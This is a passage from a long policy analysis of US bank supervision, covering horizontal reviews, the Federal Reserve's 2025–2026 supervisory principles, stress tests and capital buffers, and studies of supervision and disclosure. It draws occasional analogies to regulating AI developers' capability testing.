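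The letter does not name any bank or give the number assessed. The regional Reserve Banks sent it to the firms they supervised, mainly for use by those with large derivatives portfolios and investment-fund clients. British regulators sent a similar letter to chief executives on the same day (Bailey and Pritchard 2021, *Supervisory review of global equity finance businesses*), after reviewing the banks exposed to Archegos and others. In less than nine months, supervisors had thus passed the lesson from the banks that lost money to others in the same business. Anonymity probably concealed less than it had in the sales-practices review, since the losses were already public, but it still hid which bank had made which mistake.

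### Reviews that began with a wider problem

The Senior Supervisors Group's *Observations on Risk Management Practices during the Recent Market Turbulence* (2008) describes a review prompted by events in the summer of 2007, when investors lost confidence in securities backed by subprime mortgages (home loans to borrowers with weak credit). Seven agencies from France, Germany, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the United States wanted to know why some large firms had lost so much more than others. They sent a questionnaire to 11 banks and securities firms that competed in the affected markets and had fared differently, and met their senior managers in November. In February 2008, the agencies discussed their observations with industry representatives, including five other firms.

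Most of the losses came from large holdings of securities built from subprime mortgages. Some firms had kept the portions that would absorb losses last and treated them as nearly safe. At firms that did better, managers tended to share information across departments. Some of these firms spotted the danger as early as mid-2006, which gave them up to a year to sell or insure their holdings. Some also checked their valuations by selling a small part of a holding to see what price it fetched. Firms that did worse often relied on credit-rating agencies, although they had their own sophisticated methods for judging credit in other businesses.

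The report of March 2008 attributes none of these practices to a named firm. In the cover letter, the Senior Supervisors Group said it was publishing the results to inform the broader industry, and that each firm's main supervisor was already using them "to set expectations". It also warned that the turmoil had not ended and that its conclusions were provisional. The warning was justified, since some firms that have done well by the time of a comparison may only have been lucky. The group had found that all the firms obtained enough cash to keep operating through the end of 2007, but ten days after the report's date Bear Stearns, a large investment bank that was running out of cash, agreed to a rescue by JPMorgan Chase.

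The foreclosure review of late 2010 followed reports that multiple mortgage servicers, the companies that collect loan payments, were giving courts inaccurate documents when they repossessed homes. The Federal Reserve, the OCC, the FDIC and the Office of Thrift Supervision, which Congress later abolished, visited 14 servicers that together handled more than two-thirds of American mortgages. Their examiners followed standardized work programs, interviewed staff and read about 2,800 borrowers' files.

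They found that employees often signed sworn statements without checking them, and that the servicers barely supervised the law firms that filed the cases. The borrowers in the sample were seriously behind on their payments, but a few foreclosures should not have gone ahead, for instance because the borrower had just filed for bankruptcy. All 14 servicers had assessed themselves beforehand, and every self-assessment had missed specific weaknesses. A regulator who relied only on AI developers' own reports might well miss weaknesses too.

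The review also found that all 14 servicers used the same electronic mortgage registry and that none supervised it adequately. Examiners could not have measured this shared dependence by looking at one servicer. The agencies also examined the registry's operator, found significant weaknesses there, and took enforcement action against it.

The agencies normally would not have named the 14 servicers, but they did in 2011 because they were announcing a public enforcement action against each one. But they published only the significant problems they had found across the group, so readers could not tell which servicer had which problem. The sample was also too small for the agencies to estimate how many foreclosures had been wrongful. They required each servicer to hire an independent firm to look for harmed borrowers. By April 2012, regulators had taken such enforcement actions against 16 servicers,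 according to the Federal Reserve's *Independent Foreclosure Review*.

The Federal Reserve published *Capital Planning at Large Bank Holding Companies* in August 2013, though no scandal had prompted it. Large banks must show every year, partly through stress tests, that they have enough capital to survive a recession, and the paper reported what the Federal Reserve had learned about their planning over three rounds. The 2013 round covered 18 banks and 30 were due in 2014, according to JD Supra's *FRB Issues Paper on Capital Planning at Large Bank Holding Companies*. The 12 additional banks could therefore read about the others' mistakes before their own assessments.

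Publications like this one, called range-of-practice reports, describe weaker and stronger ways of doing the same job without naming the banks that use them. The Federal Reserve found that some banks could not show that their plans covered all their risks. Others used recession scenarios that missed risks particular to their business, or could not explain how they had set their capital targets. All 18 banks had difficulty in at least one area, although many were among the best in several others.

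### The dispute over the best bank's practice

Critics of horizontal reviews think they turn the best bank's practice into an unwritten rule. No regulation requires Harbour to assume it would lose 15 per cent of its deposits. But examiners who have seen Northgate's figure may ask why Harbour's is so much lower, and Harbour may raise it to avoid an MRA. If another bank then settles on 18 per cent, examiners may start asking about that figure. The standard would have risen twice without a public proposal or anyone checking whether the extra caution is worth its cost.

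A related complaint is that comparison makes banks alike. After the review, six banks that had made separate guesses about their depositors would all use Northgate's approach. If that approach is wrong, they will all run short of cash at the same time and have to sell the same assets to raise it.

The Federal Reserve's 2013 statements partly support the critics. It criticized banks that "fall short of leading practice" and predicted that its expectations would change as capital planning practices advanced. A bank could therefore satisfy its supervisors one year and disappoint them the next without changing anything. The bonus review is evidence against the critics, because in it the Federal Reserve asked each bank to develop its own methods and warned that a single formula would not suit them all. It still praised one "leading-edge" practice, which was to charge businesses for the risk of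 running short of cash when calculating the profits that determined bonuses. A bank that read this would probably have considered adopting the practice.

The fear that horizontal reviews make banks too similar is harder to assess, because banks also imitate one another on their own. In 2007 several large firms had relied on the same rating agencies and made similar mistakes. The Senior Supervisors Group discovered this by comparing the firms, and it recommended using several measures of risk. Comparison can therefore reduce dangerous uniformity, provided supervisors don't insist that every bank adopt the same new method.

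Barr, a Federal Reserve governor who preceded Michelle Bowman as vice chair for supervision, defended horizontal reviews in November 2025. He argued that financial risks change faster than regulations, and that comparing banks can reveal patterns that "might otherwise go undetected". He also argued that it makes supervision fairer, because examiners judge each bank on comparable evidence. He denied that the reviews are meant to impose rigid benchmarks, and warned that severely limiting the reviews would make it harder to deal with emerging problems.

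The published cases support Barr's claim about fairness and shared risks better than his claim about early warning. Most of these reviews began after the damage was visible. The clearest exception is the OCC's discovery that other banks had incentives like Wells Fargo's. But the public record probably understates what reviews catch early. If supervisors notice a weakness at six banks and the banks correct it, the supervisors have no reason to announce it and the banks are not allowed to, so it is difficult for anyone outside the agencies to judge how well reviews provide early warning.

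### The principles of 2025 and 2026

Aiken and Williams (2025) gave the Federal Reserve's supervision staff new instructions in *Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles*, a memo dated 29 October 2025. The Federal Reserve released it on 18 November, the day of Barr's speech. The memo put into practice the priorities of Bowman, whom President Trump had named vice chair that March (Fortune, 2025). In a statement quoted by Mondaq, she described the new approach as sharpening supervision rather than narrowing it.

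The memo contains three rules on horizontal reviews of large banks:

- Staff should no longer conduct one unless the Deputy Director of Supervision decides that its benefits, to the safety of the banks under review or to the stability of the financial system, outweigh its costs.
- Examiners should judge each bank by what supervisors expect of it, and not by "whatever practice within the peer group is considered to be the best".
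- The Federal Reserve should disclose the results in confidence to the banks it reviewed, including comparisons across them.

Sullivan & Cromwell's *Federal Reserve Releases Internal Memo Outlining Changed Approach to Bank Supervision* (2025) calls the first rule "a presumption against conducting horizontal reviews". The presumption binds only the Federal Reserve. The law firm Simpson Thacher notes that the OCC and the FDIC did not address such reviews in the supervisory changes they proposed the same month.

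*Updated Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles* (Guynn and Williams, 2026), a memo dated 21 April 2026, kept all three rules, changing only the name they use for the group containing the largest American banks. It also raised the general standard for criticism. Examiners may now issue an MRA on safety grounds only if a deficiency has significantly harmed the bank's finances, or would create a significant probability of significant harm if left uncorrected. A bank that merely trails its rivals would receive a non-binding observation at most.

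The update also rewards banks that find their own problems. If a bank identifies a deficiency and promptly starts a reasonable fix, supervisors will normally record an observation instead of issuing an MRA. This gives banks a reason to be frank in the self-assessments that may begin a review. A similar rule might encourage an AI developer to report a dangerous capability before the regulator found it, although a threshold rule would presumably still require the developer to restrict the model.

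Supervisors conduct a review to find out what they don't know, so its benefits are hard to weigh in advance. Before the foreclosure review, nobody could have put a value on discovering that 14 servicers had all neglected the same registry. The test also covers only the safety of banks and the stability of the system, so preventing harm to customers doesn't count as a benefit in itself. If the Federal Reserve had been considering a review of sales practices like the OCC's, 10,000 unauthorized accounts among more than 500 million would have been hard to present as a threat to any bank's survival. Barr reports a plan to cut the Board's supervision division, which helps to run these reviews, by 30 per cent by the end of 2026, so fewer people will be available for the reviews that do pass the test.

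The ban on judging by the best peer addresses the critics' main complaint, but only if the expectations come from somewhere other than the comparison. In 2008 the Senior Supervisors Group turned practices it had observed at the better firms into expectations for all firms. Neither memo prevents supervisors from doing this between reviews. Publishing the expectations beforehand would help. An AI regulator would find this harder than the Federal Reserve does, at least initially, because it would have no long-standing guidance on how thoroughly a developer should test a model. In its first review, it would more or less have to use the developers' own methods as the standard.

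### The supervisor as a channel between rivals

The rule on disclosing comparisons has received less attention than the presumption against reviews, but it matters more for the AI proposal. In 2020, the Federal Reserve Board refused to let banks in the same review exchange their results. It now has its staff give each bank a comparison with the others, so information still passes between rivals through the supervisor.

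A bank that receives a criticism can use the comparison to check whether the supervisor has treated it like its competitors, which it could not do if it saw only its own letter. The supervisor controls what the comparison contains, and can remove names or leave out figures that would identify a bank. Both memos call for confidential comparisons "across the in-scope institutions" but do not specify whether the banks should be anonymous.

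The harm a comparison could do depends on its subject. In the deposit example, Harbour learns that its rivals expect larger withdrawals, which has limited commercial value. A comparison from the bonus review could have shown each bank how its competitors paid the traders it was trying to hire. Banks that exchanged such figures directly would risk an antitrust case. When a supervisor passes them on, the banks haven't agreed to anything, but each still learns what the others pay.

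Disclosure may also bring back the imitation that the rule against judging by the best peer is meant to discourage. Once Harbour has seen a range from 4 to 15 per cent, it can tell without an examiner that 5 per cent is low. It may move towards the middle to avoid being conspicuous, and so may Northgate, which now knows that every competitor is less cautious. If Northgate lowers its estimate, the review will have weakened the bank with the best evidence.

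AI developers would face the same temptation. Suppose a regulator tells developer A that its hacking test was the most thorough in the group, and tells developer B that its test was the least thorough. B has a reason to improve, but A has a reason to spend less on testing next time, especially if its thorough test led to restrictions on its model. A minimum standard for elicitation would limit how much A could cut back.

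If the comparison included scores as well as testing effort, each developer would also learn how far its rivals had progressed. Even without scores, a description of the tools and training A used could help B bring out the same capability. The bank memos contain no guidance on which details to leave out.

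## Stress tests: a common test with published results

Horizontal reviews usually end in private letters to the banks. The Federal Reserve also compares large banks through its stress test, which calculates how much capital each would lose in the same hypothetical recession. But it publishes each bank's stress test results every June. These results help set the bank's capital requirement, which makes the stress test the closest banking precedent for a common AI test with legal consequences.

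### One recession for every bank

The test covers banking groups with at least $100 billion in assets, including the American holding companies of foreign banks. The largest take it every year and smaller ones generally every other year. The 2026 round included 32 banks, according to regreport.info's *Fed keeps current stress capital buffer for 2026 round of tests* (2026).

All the banks tested face the same scenario. In the 2026 version, unemployment rose to 10 per cent, house prices fell by about 30 per cent and commercial property prices by 39 per cent. Banks with large trading businesses also face a sudden shock to financial markets, and some must absorb the default of the trading partner whose failure would cost them most. The Federal Reserve does not intend any of this as a forecast.

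Each bank regularly reports the details of its loans, securities and revenues. The Federal Reserve's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) extended these reports for another three years. The Federal Reserve's copies are confidential supervisory information (CSI), like other records it obtains through supervision.

The Federal Reserve then runs the data and the scenario through 21 models of its own, which the Federal Reserve's *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025) describes. For most types of loan, it calculates the loss in each quarter by multiplying three estimates:

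*loss = probability of default × share of the loan lost after default × amount owed at default*

Suppose that Northgate, the cautious bank from the deposit example, has $10 billion of loans on office buildings. If the model predicts that 3 per cent of the loans will default in one quarter and that Northgate will lose 40 per cent of each defaulted loan, the loss for that quarter is $120 million. The Federal Reserve repeats the calculation for nine quarters, adds losses on other assets and subtracts the total from the bank's projected revenue. It assumes that Northgate keeps lending as much as before, so the bank can't pass by planning to lend less.

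Under the Federal Reserve's principles, these models should be independent of the banks' own projections and produce results that are comparable across banks. Unlike in the deposit example, the same method applies to every bank, so a worse result reflects a difference in the banks' businesses, as far as the models can capture it. The Federal Reserve accepts that the models miss some features specific to individual banks. The largest banks must also run the scenario through their own models, which helps supervisors judge how well each bank understands its risks.

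### From a projected loss to a capital requirement

The main result is the common equity tier 1 ratio, which is the bank's highest-quality capital divided by its risk-weighted assets. Regulators calculate risk-weighted assets by counting risky assets more heavily than safe ones.

The fall in this ratio largely determines the bank's stress capital buffer, the extra capital it must hold above the minimum. Federal Reserve (2020) introduced this buffer in place of a fixed one of 2.5 per cent. The formula, which has a floor of 2.5 per cent, is:

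*buffer = (starting ratio − lowest projected ratio) + (four quarters of planned common dividends ÷ risk-weighted assets)*

Suppose Northgate has $300 billion in assets, which come to $200 billion after risk-weighting, and $24 billion of capital.

| Step | Amount | Share of risk-weighted assets |
|---|---|---|
| Starting capital | $24.0 billion | 12.0% |
| Capital in the worst quarter | $18.2 billion | 9.1% |
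| Projected fall | $5.8 billion | 2.9% |
| Planned dividends over four quarters | $0.8 billion | 0.4% |
| Stress capital buffer | $6.6 billion | 3.3% |

The formula adds dividends separately because the projection leaves them out. Northgate must also meet the 4.5 per cent minimum for every bank, so its total requirement is 7.8 per cent. It has 12 per cent, well above this. If it fell below 7.8 per cent, it would face limits on payments to shareholders and on executives' bonuses, as American Banker's *Fed sets this year's capital requirements for large banks* explains. Examiners would not have to persuade the bank that anything was wrong before the limits applied.

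The formula is still in force, but under rules that the Federal Reserve completed on 30 September 2026, from 2028 it will use the average result of the two most recent tests for banks that took part in both. The original proposal leaves dividends out of the average, according to *Fed Gives Big Banks Stress Test Breather*, from the regulatory summary site PRIA. If Northgate's projected fall were 2.9 points one year and 1.9 the next, the current formula would cut its buffer from 3.3 per cent to the floor of 2.5. With averaging, the second year's buffer would be 2.8 per cent.

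The Federal Reserve's *Large Bank Capital Requirements* (2026) lists buffers for 33 banks, and they differ widely. JPMorgan Chase has a buffer of 2.5 per cent, Goldman Sachs 3.4, Morgan Stanley 4.3 and one of Deutsche Bank's American companies 11.5. Fourteen of the banks are at the floor of 2.5 per cent, including two whose buffers do not yet reflect any test. A better test result would not lower the requirement for a bank already at the floor.

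These figures are also out of date, because in February 2026 the Federal Reserve's Board voted to keep existing buffers until 2027, when it could use models the public had commented on. Officials can therefore suspend a legal formula even if it normally applies automatically. *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake* (Campbell, 2026) reported that total capital in the June 2026 test fell by less than in any test since the 2020 reform. No bank's buffer changed as a result. Barr (2026) dissented from the freeze in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension*, arguing that requirements should reflect the banks' current risks.

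### What the Federal Reserve has published since 2009

Officials first published stress test results for named banks during the financial crisis, in early 2009, when investors could not tell which large banks would survive the recession. The Federal Reserve, the OCC and the FDIC tested the 19 largest American banking groups, and on 7 May they announced that these groups could lose about $600 billion over two years if the recession deepened. Ten of the 19 had to raise a total of about $75 billion in capital, including almost $34 billion for Bank of America.

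The agencies published the results, despite their usual secrecy, because they believed uncertainty about every bank was doing more damage than bad news about some would. The Treasury had also promised capital to any group that could not raise it privately, so the announcement that a bank was short of capital came with a credible plan for filling the gap. An AI regulator that announced a dangerous capability would need something equivalent, such as restrictions already in place on the model.

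Supporters credit the tests with making banks stronger. In *Statement on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension*, Federal Reserve governor Cook (2026) says that the annual tests, which began in 2011, let supervisors warn banks about weaknesses well before they threatened the financial system. Since 2009 the tested banks have more than doubled their common equity capital ratios and added over $1 trillion in common equity. But governments also tightened capital rules after the crisis, so the tests deserve only part of the credit, and publishing the results deserves even less.

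The Federal Reserve did not publish individual banks' results from its first annual stress test in 2011, but it has published them since 2012. The Dodd-Frank Act, the main American law passed in response to the 2008 financial crisis, requires a public summary. The Federal Reserve now goes further and publishes each bank's projected losses, revenues, expenses and capital ratios.

For several years, the Federal Reserve also published a judgement that no formula could produce. Its *Capital Plan and Stress Test Rules* (2014) describes a yearly review in which the Federal Reserve could issue a "qualitative objection", rejecting a bank's plans for dividends and share buybacks because its capital planning process was poor, even if it had enough capital. Citigroup received one in 2014, although its projected capital had stayed above the minimum.

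The Federal Reserve later removed the qualitative objection from its rules, explaining that every bank had passed the required number of these evaluations. Supervisors still assess capital planning, but they share their findings with the bank in confidence, and their opinion of its management is again part of the examination. The published results are now mainly the models' calculations.

The Federal Reserve published much less about its 2023 climate exercise. It asked the six largest American banks to estimate how a severe hurricane in the Northeast and a shift away from fossil fuels would affect some of their loans. The banks used their own models, and the results had no effect on their capital requirements. In May 2024 the Federal Reserve released only combined results. This suited an exploratory exercise, because the banks' methods varied too much for a ranking to mean much.

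With only a few AI developers, combined results would reveal more about each one. If a regulator published the average score of three developers, each could use its own score to work out the average of the other two. With only two developers, each could work out the other's exact score.

### The dispute over publishing the models

Until recently, the Federal Reserve told banks much more about the scenario than about the models. It gave them the scenario by 15 February each year, but the test used their balance sheets from the previous 31 December, so banks couldn't rearrange them in response. It described the models only in outline, and although it began listing each model's main variables in 2019, a bank still couldn't work out exactly how a new line of business would affect its buffer.

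On 23 December 2024 the Federal Reserve said that it would propose opening the models and scenarios to public comment. Bank and business groups sued the next day, according to a letter from the Senate Banking Committee. They complained that the Federal Reserve was in effect setting binding capital requirements with its models without giving outsiders the chance to comment on them that administrative law requires for rules.

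The Federal Reserve Board proposed full disclosure of its stress test models in October 2025 by a vote of six to one, according to American Banker's *Fed proposal would publish full stress test models*. It published the equations, variables and coefficients with the proposal. The Board approved the final rules by the same vote on 30 September 2026, according to Campbell (2026) in *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*. The final rules are largely similar to the proposals, according to *BC dos EUA encerra alterações para elevar transparência e responsabilidade*, from the Brazilian outlet TNOnline. Each year the Federal Reserve will invite comments on the scenario and on any material change to the models. The 2027 test will be the first under the new rules.

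On 3 December, the groups told a federal court in Ohio that they were dropping the suit (Hill, 2026, *Bank Groups Drop Fed Stress-Testing Suit After Overhaul*). They include the Bank Policy Institute and the American Bankers Association, according to the Chinese financial site CFi.CN (2026, *美联储压力测试透明度提升 银行资本规划空间扩大*). The groups were satisfied with the new disclosures and with averaging, but still wanted changes to the model of fees and other non-interest income.

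One argument for disclosure is fairness, since a bank that must hold an extra $1 billion because of an equation should be able to see the equation and object to it. The Federal Reserve also expects academics and analysts to find errors, which would make the models more accurate. Banks could plan better if they knew how much capital a new business would need, and investors could better judge the risks each bank was taking. A bank already has 15 days to ask the Federal Reserve to reconsider its buffer, and it could make a stronger request if it knew how the buffer was calculated.

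The main objection to a known test is that banks will fit their portfolios to it. Suppose Northgate has $10 billion in loans and expects to lose 5 per cent of it in a severe recession, and the Federal Reserve's model projects the same loss. Northgate reads the model and finds another type of loan with a projected loss of 4 per cent, although it expects 9 per cent based on its own records. If it moves the whole $10 billion into those loans, its projected loss falls by $100 million while the loss it expects rises by $400 million. If other banks make the same move, many of them will hold the same underestimated risk.

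In *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*, Barr (2025) explains that he voted against the proposal for this and other reasons. He expects banks to complain about models that overstate their losses and keep quiet about those that understate them, so each round of comments could push requirements down. He also thinks that consultation will make the models slow to change and that banks will put less effort into understanding risks the models leave out. Finally, he objects that the Federal Reserve released the details before asking whether it should, so it could not take the details back if the comments showed that disclosure was a mistake.

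The new rules make it harder for a bank to improve its result with a last-minute trade. The proposal moved the starting date for the banks' balance sheets from 31 December to 30 September, and KPMG notes that the Federal Reserve would publish the scenario after that date. Under the final rules, banks with large trading businesses will also face two market shocks each year, and only the more damaging one will count for each bank. Neither measure does much to stop a bank from spending several years building up loans whose losses the model underestimates.

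It is unclear how much the reforms will lower capital requirements. Barr calculated that the proposed changes to the models of credit, market and operational risk would have raised projected capital ratios by about one percentage point, or roughly $115 billion, in 2024 or 2025. The Federal Reserve expected changes to its revenue model to offset most of this. It now predicts that total requirements will not change materially and that their year-to-year swings will shrink by about half. Barr doubts that the offset will last, because the new revenue model relies partly on the industry's own estimates, which banks will have a reason to make more optimistic.

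Both sides have a good argument but little direct evidence. Barr pointed out that the proposal acknowledged more gaming but included no attempt to estimate its effect, and the new models have not yet been used to set any bank's buffer. His point about irreversibility is the most relevant to AI. A bank supervisor can replace a model that banks have learned to exploit, but an AI regulator that published a dangerous elicitation method could not stop people from using it.

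### An industry-wide buffer that has stayed at zero

Each bank's stress capital buffer depends on its own stress test result. Banking's nearest equivalent to an industry-wide threshold rule is the countercyclical capital buffer, which regulators introduced after the financial crisis. It is meant to make large banks build up capital while lending is booming and let them use it when borrowers start to default.

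In the United States, the Federal Reserve Board can set this buffer at up to 2.5 per cent of risk-weighted assets. Banks normally have a year to comply with an increase, while a cut takes effect almost immediately. An increase lapses after 12 months unless the Board renews it. If the Board set the buffer at 1 per cent and all of Northgate's business were American, the bank's requirement would rise by $2 billion, from 7.8 to 8.8 per cent, however cautiously it had lent.

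The Federal Reserve Board has never set the countercyclical capital buffer above zero. In March 2019 it voted four to one to leave it there, with Governor Lael Brainard dissenting. The capital requirements of June 2026 still include no such buffer. JPMorgan Chase's 11.5 per cent requirement, for example, consists of the 4.5 per cent minimum, a 2.5 per cent stress capital buffer and a 4.5 per cent surcharge for its importance to the world's financial system. The United Kingdom had raised its countercyclical buffer to 1 per cent before the pandemic and cut it to zero in March 2020, when banks needed room to lend. American regulators could not do the same because their buffer was already at zero.

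The Board's members could reasonably think that American banks' other requirements were already high enough. But the buffer depends on a vote that no test result obliges the Board to take, and that would impose a cost on every large bank because of a danger that had not yet done any harm. A legislature that wanted an AI rule to restrict the whole industry could avoid relying on such a vote by specifying in the rule which test result triggers the restrictions, but it would then have to trust the test.

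In June 2020, the Federal Reserve suspended share buybacks and capped dividends at all large banks, including the strong ones. It had first examined how 34 large banks would cope with several possible courses of the pandemic recession. It published individual results from the ordinary stress test, but only combined results from this extra analysis. This is a useful precedent for binding a whole industry without telling each firm how its rivals performed. AI would be a harder case because everyone already knew about the pandemic, while a rival developer's test result would be secret.

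### What is secret, what is public and what binds

| Part of the system | Who can see it | Effect on the bank |
|---|---|---|
| The bank's detailed loan and trading data, as reported | The bank and its supervisors | No direct effect |
| The scenario | The public | The same for every bank, with an extra market shock for some |
| The supervisor's models | The public, in full detail since October 2025 | No direct effect |
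| Projected losses, revenues and capital ratios | The public, by bank | The fall in the main ratio determines most of the buffer |
| The stress capital buffer | The public, by bank | Binds the bank automatically, unless the Board suspends the update as it did in 2026 |
| The supervisors' opinion of the bank's capital planning | The bank and its supervisors | May lead to an MRA or a lower rating |
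| The countercyclical capital buffer | The public | Would bind all the largest banks, but only after a vote by the Board |

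## Statistical studies of secrecy and publicity in bank supervision

The case for copying bank supervision combines three claims: that supervision makes banks less risky, that publishing supervisors' decisions changes how people behave, and that comparing banks reveals things that examining each bank separately would miss. Economists have found good evidence for the first claim and reasonable evidence for the second. The main studies contain almost no direct evidence for the third, although it is the claim an AI regulator would depend on most.

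Comparing closely supervised banks with other banks is a misleading test of the first claim, because supervisors spend more time at banks in trouble. The most closely supervised banks therefore tend to have more bad loans and less stable profits. To measure the effect of supervision, researchers need banks that received more or less of it for reasons unrelated to their condition.

### Banks with more supervision and banks with less

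*The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2016) uses the geography of the Federal Reserve to explain why banks of similar size might receive different amounts of supervisory attention. Each of the twelve regional Reserve Banks supervises the banking groups in its own district, and the district boundaries date back to the Federal Reserve Act of 1913. In 2014 the fifth-largest group in the St Louis district had $11.6 billion in assets, while the fifth-largest in New York had $516 billion. If each Reserve Bank concentrates on its own largest banks, a $12 billion bank will get more attention in St Louis than in New York.

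Examiners' confidential time records show that from 2006 to 2014 they spent at least twice as many hours on the top banks in each district, roughly the five largest, as on similar banks that ranked lower. The difference remained after the researchers allowed for size, complexity, performance and confidential ratings.

The researchers then matched each top bank with two lower-ranked banks of similar size, complexity, local market share and type of business in other districts. Between 1991 and 2014, the share of loans that had gone bad was about a quarter lower at the top banks, and their earnings were about 40 per cent less volatile. They found no significant difference in profitability or growth. The gap in bad loans was widest during downturns, when bank failures do the most harm.

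By one estimate, banks that receive 20 per cent more supervisory time have earnings that are 9 to 10 per cent less volatile. For a bank with $10 billion in assets, that reduction in volatility protects against failure about as much as an extra $150 million to $200 million of capital.

The earnings result is firmer than the one for bad loans. When the researchers allowed for differences between districts, the gap in average bad loans became small enough that it could be due to chance. The study's main weakness is that a bank's rank isn't random. The biggest bank in a region may have better managers or more loyal customers, and matching can't fully rule this out. The study also leaves out the country's largest banks, because no similar bank ranks low in another district. The largest top-ranked bank with a match had just under $100 billion in assets, about the size at which the Federal Reserve's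 stress test now begins.

From late 2009 to 2014, the years with data on matters requiring attention (MRAs), the top banks did not receive significantly more MRAs than other banks. Examiners may have used the extra attention to influence these banks through conversation, or safer banks may have given them less to criticize. Either way, anyone judging supervisors by how many MRAs they issued would have missed the effect.

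*The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking* (Kandrac and Schlusche, 2018) studies a case in which supervision almost disappeared. In the early 1980s, an office in Little Rock, Arkansas, supervised the savings and loan associations (mainly home lenders) in Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi, New Mexico and Texas. In September 1983 the office moved to Dallas, mainly because Dallas had better transport links. Of the 48 employees in the supervision division, 37 resigned rather than move. Only two field supervisors stayed, and they divided almost 500 institutions between them. Supervision did not return to normal for about two years.

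In a conference discussion of the paper, the economist Asaf Manela (2018) pointed out that a weak economy can increase risk and reduce supervision at the same time. The Little Rock move largely avoids this problem because the reason for it was unrelated to the institutions' condition. Kandrac and Schlusche compared federally chartered institutions in the district with those elsewhere, which were subject to the same federal regulations. Any difference that emerged after the move should therefore reflect supervision rather than differences in regulation.

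Their main measure of risk was the share of assets in commercial property, construction and similar investments, which Congress had recently allowed these institutions to make on a large scale. After the move, this share rose by an average of about 3.5 percentage points more in the affected district than elsewhere, and the difference exceeded 7 points by the end of 1985. Institutions in the district also grew 15 to 21 per cent more than those elsewhere.

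Their reported capital ratios also rose slightly, but only because they relied more on accounting devices that inflated the figures. Excluding these items, their capital fell by about 1 per cent of assets relative to institutions elsewhere. An AI regulator that read developers' safety reports without inspecting the models could be misled in the same way.

Kandrac and Schlusche also find the effect when they compare Arkansas with neighbouring Missouri. Neither state produced much oil, which is evidence against the rival explanation that the effect came from the recent oil boom in Texas and Louisiana. Commercial banks in the affected district, which had different supervisors, did not increase their risky lending relative to similar banks elsewhere. The increase in risky lending stopped in early 1986, when other districts agreed to send 250 supervisors and examiners for six weeks. These visitors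 had no previous knowledge of the institutions, which is mildly encouraging for a new AI regulator, although they did know the business and the rules.

The authors attribute about 24 additional failures to the loss of supervisors, at a cost of $5.4 billion to the deposit insurance fund. This estimate is rougher than the others because they calculated it from the link between risky assets and failure in other districts. According to the published version, *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking* (2021), the district's failures were expensive because officials took longer to close insolvent institutions and because the insurance fund ended up with more of their bad assets.

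The study's main weakness is that it covers one region and one extreme event. The institutions had little capital and had just entered an unfamiliar business, so they could do a lot of damage quickly. Their behaviour under two field supervisors is a poor guide to the effect of a smaller cut, such as the planned 30 per cent reduction in the Federal Reserve Board's supervision division.

Other researchers have reached similar conclusions by different methods. Liberty Street Economics, a New York Fed blog, lists studies that use a bank's distance from its supervisors' office or changes in the size threshold for certain reviews. Hirtle and colleagues cite work that links more frequent mandatory examinations to lower loan losses, and the closure of nearby supervisory offices to greater risk. The agreement among these studies supports the claim more strongly than any one of them does alone.

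*Regulatory Burden and Bank Risk*, by Chronopoulos, Wilson and Yilmaz, provides newer but less direct evidence. The study followed 91 banking groups from 2015 to early 2020 and found that risk and profitability both rose at large banks that a 2018 law had freed from some requirements. Because Congress changed the rules themselves, the result is more informative about regulation than about supervision.

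All this research supports American bank supervision, which is mostly confidential. None of these studies compares secret findings with published ones, so they don't show that supervision works because it is confidential.

### What changed when enforcement orders became public

*Regulators' Disclosure Decisions* (Kleymenova and Tomy, 2019) comes closer to making that comparison. American regulators have issued formal enforcement orders against banks since 1966 but did not have to publish them until August 1989. The FDIC had proposed publication in 1985, but only 57 of the 768 letters it received were in favour, and banks warned of runs. Congress required it four years later, after a wave of failures among savings institutions. MRAs and other informal findings stayed secret.

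The researchers requested the earlier orders from the FDIC and the National Archives under the Freedom of Information Act, without success. But when a regulator lifted an old order after August 1989, it had to publish the termination, which named the bank and gave the date of the original order. The researchers used these notices to identify a set of secret orders from the four years before the law, and compared them with the public orders that followed.

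After a public order, a bank's deposits fell by 3.2 to 7 per cent relative to the change after a secret one. Uninsured deposits, whose owners had the most to lose, also fell sharply. The banks' capital ratios and loan quality improved modestly.

Chicago Booth's *Banking Regulators Operate Differently under Public Scrutiny* describes a later version of the research. Banks that received a public order were 36 to 45 per cent more likely to fail than banks that had received a secret one and, according to Chicago Booth, failed nearly nine months sooner. Publication may have caused some banks to fail that would otherwise have recovered. It may also have hastened failures that were going to happen anyway, which would have been an improvement because Kandrac and Schlusche found that delay made failures more expensive.

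Kleymenova and Tomy estimate that regulators also became five times more likely to issue an order once orders were public. Regulators also relied more on information that outsiders could see. Under secrecy, a bank at the 75th percentile for its share of bad assets was 1.27 times as likely to receive an order as one at the 25th, and after 1989 it was 1.81 times as likely. Kleymenova and Tomy (2022), in *Observing Enforcement*, add that regulators intervened sooner, and that orders became longer and contained more standard wording.

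A regulator has clear reasons to do this. If a bank looks bad in its published accounts, the public may ask why the regulator has done nothing, and an order against the bank is easy to defend. An order based on information only examiners have is harder to justify in public. Publication may therefore have made supervisors less lenient towards visibly weak banks, while also discouraging them from using the private information that makes supervision valuable.

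Unlike the risk of deposit withdrawals, this concern also applies to AI, because an AI regulator would have to answer to journalists and politicians too. If it had to publish every decision, it might restrict a model that had done well on a public hacking benchmark but hesitate to restrict one whose dangerous capability had appeared only in a confidential test.

The researchers could find only secret orders still in force in August 1989. An order issued in 1986 and lifted in 1988 left no public trace. The figures therefore undercount secret orders, and the fivefold increase is probably too high. The researchers restricted the comparison to four years because orders usually took two to four years to resolve, which reduces the undercount but does not eliminate it.

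Congress also made other changes to banking law in 1989, when many banks were in trouble, and those changes could have led to more orders even if the orders had stayed secret. The 2022 version partly answers this objection. Regulators intervened sooner and more often in counties where more people read local newspapers, even though the other changes presumably applied everywhere. These counties may differ in other ways, but the pattern is what one would expect if publicity mattered.

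### Investors' reactions to stress tests

Researchers who study published stress tests mostly look at share prices. In an event study, they estimate how a bank's shares would have moved on a given day without the announcement and compare that with how they actually moved. If the market falls by 1 per cent and Northgate's shares, which normally follow it closely, fall by 4 per cent, the extra 3 per cent fall is the "abnormal return". A large abnormal return suggests that investors have learned something new.

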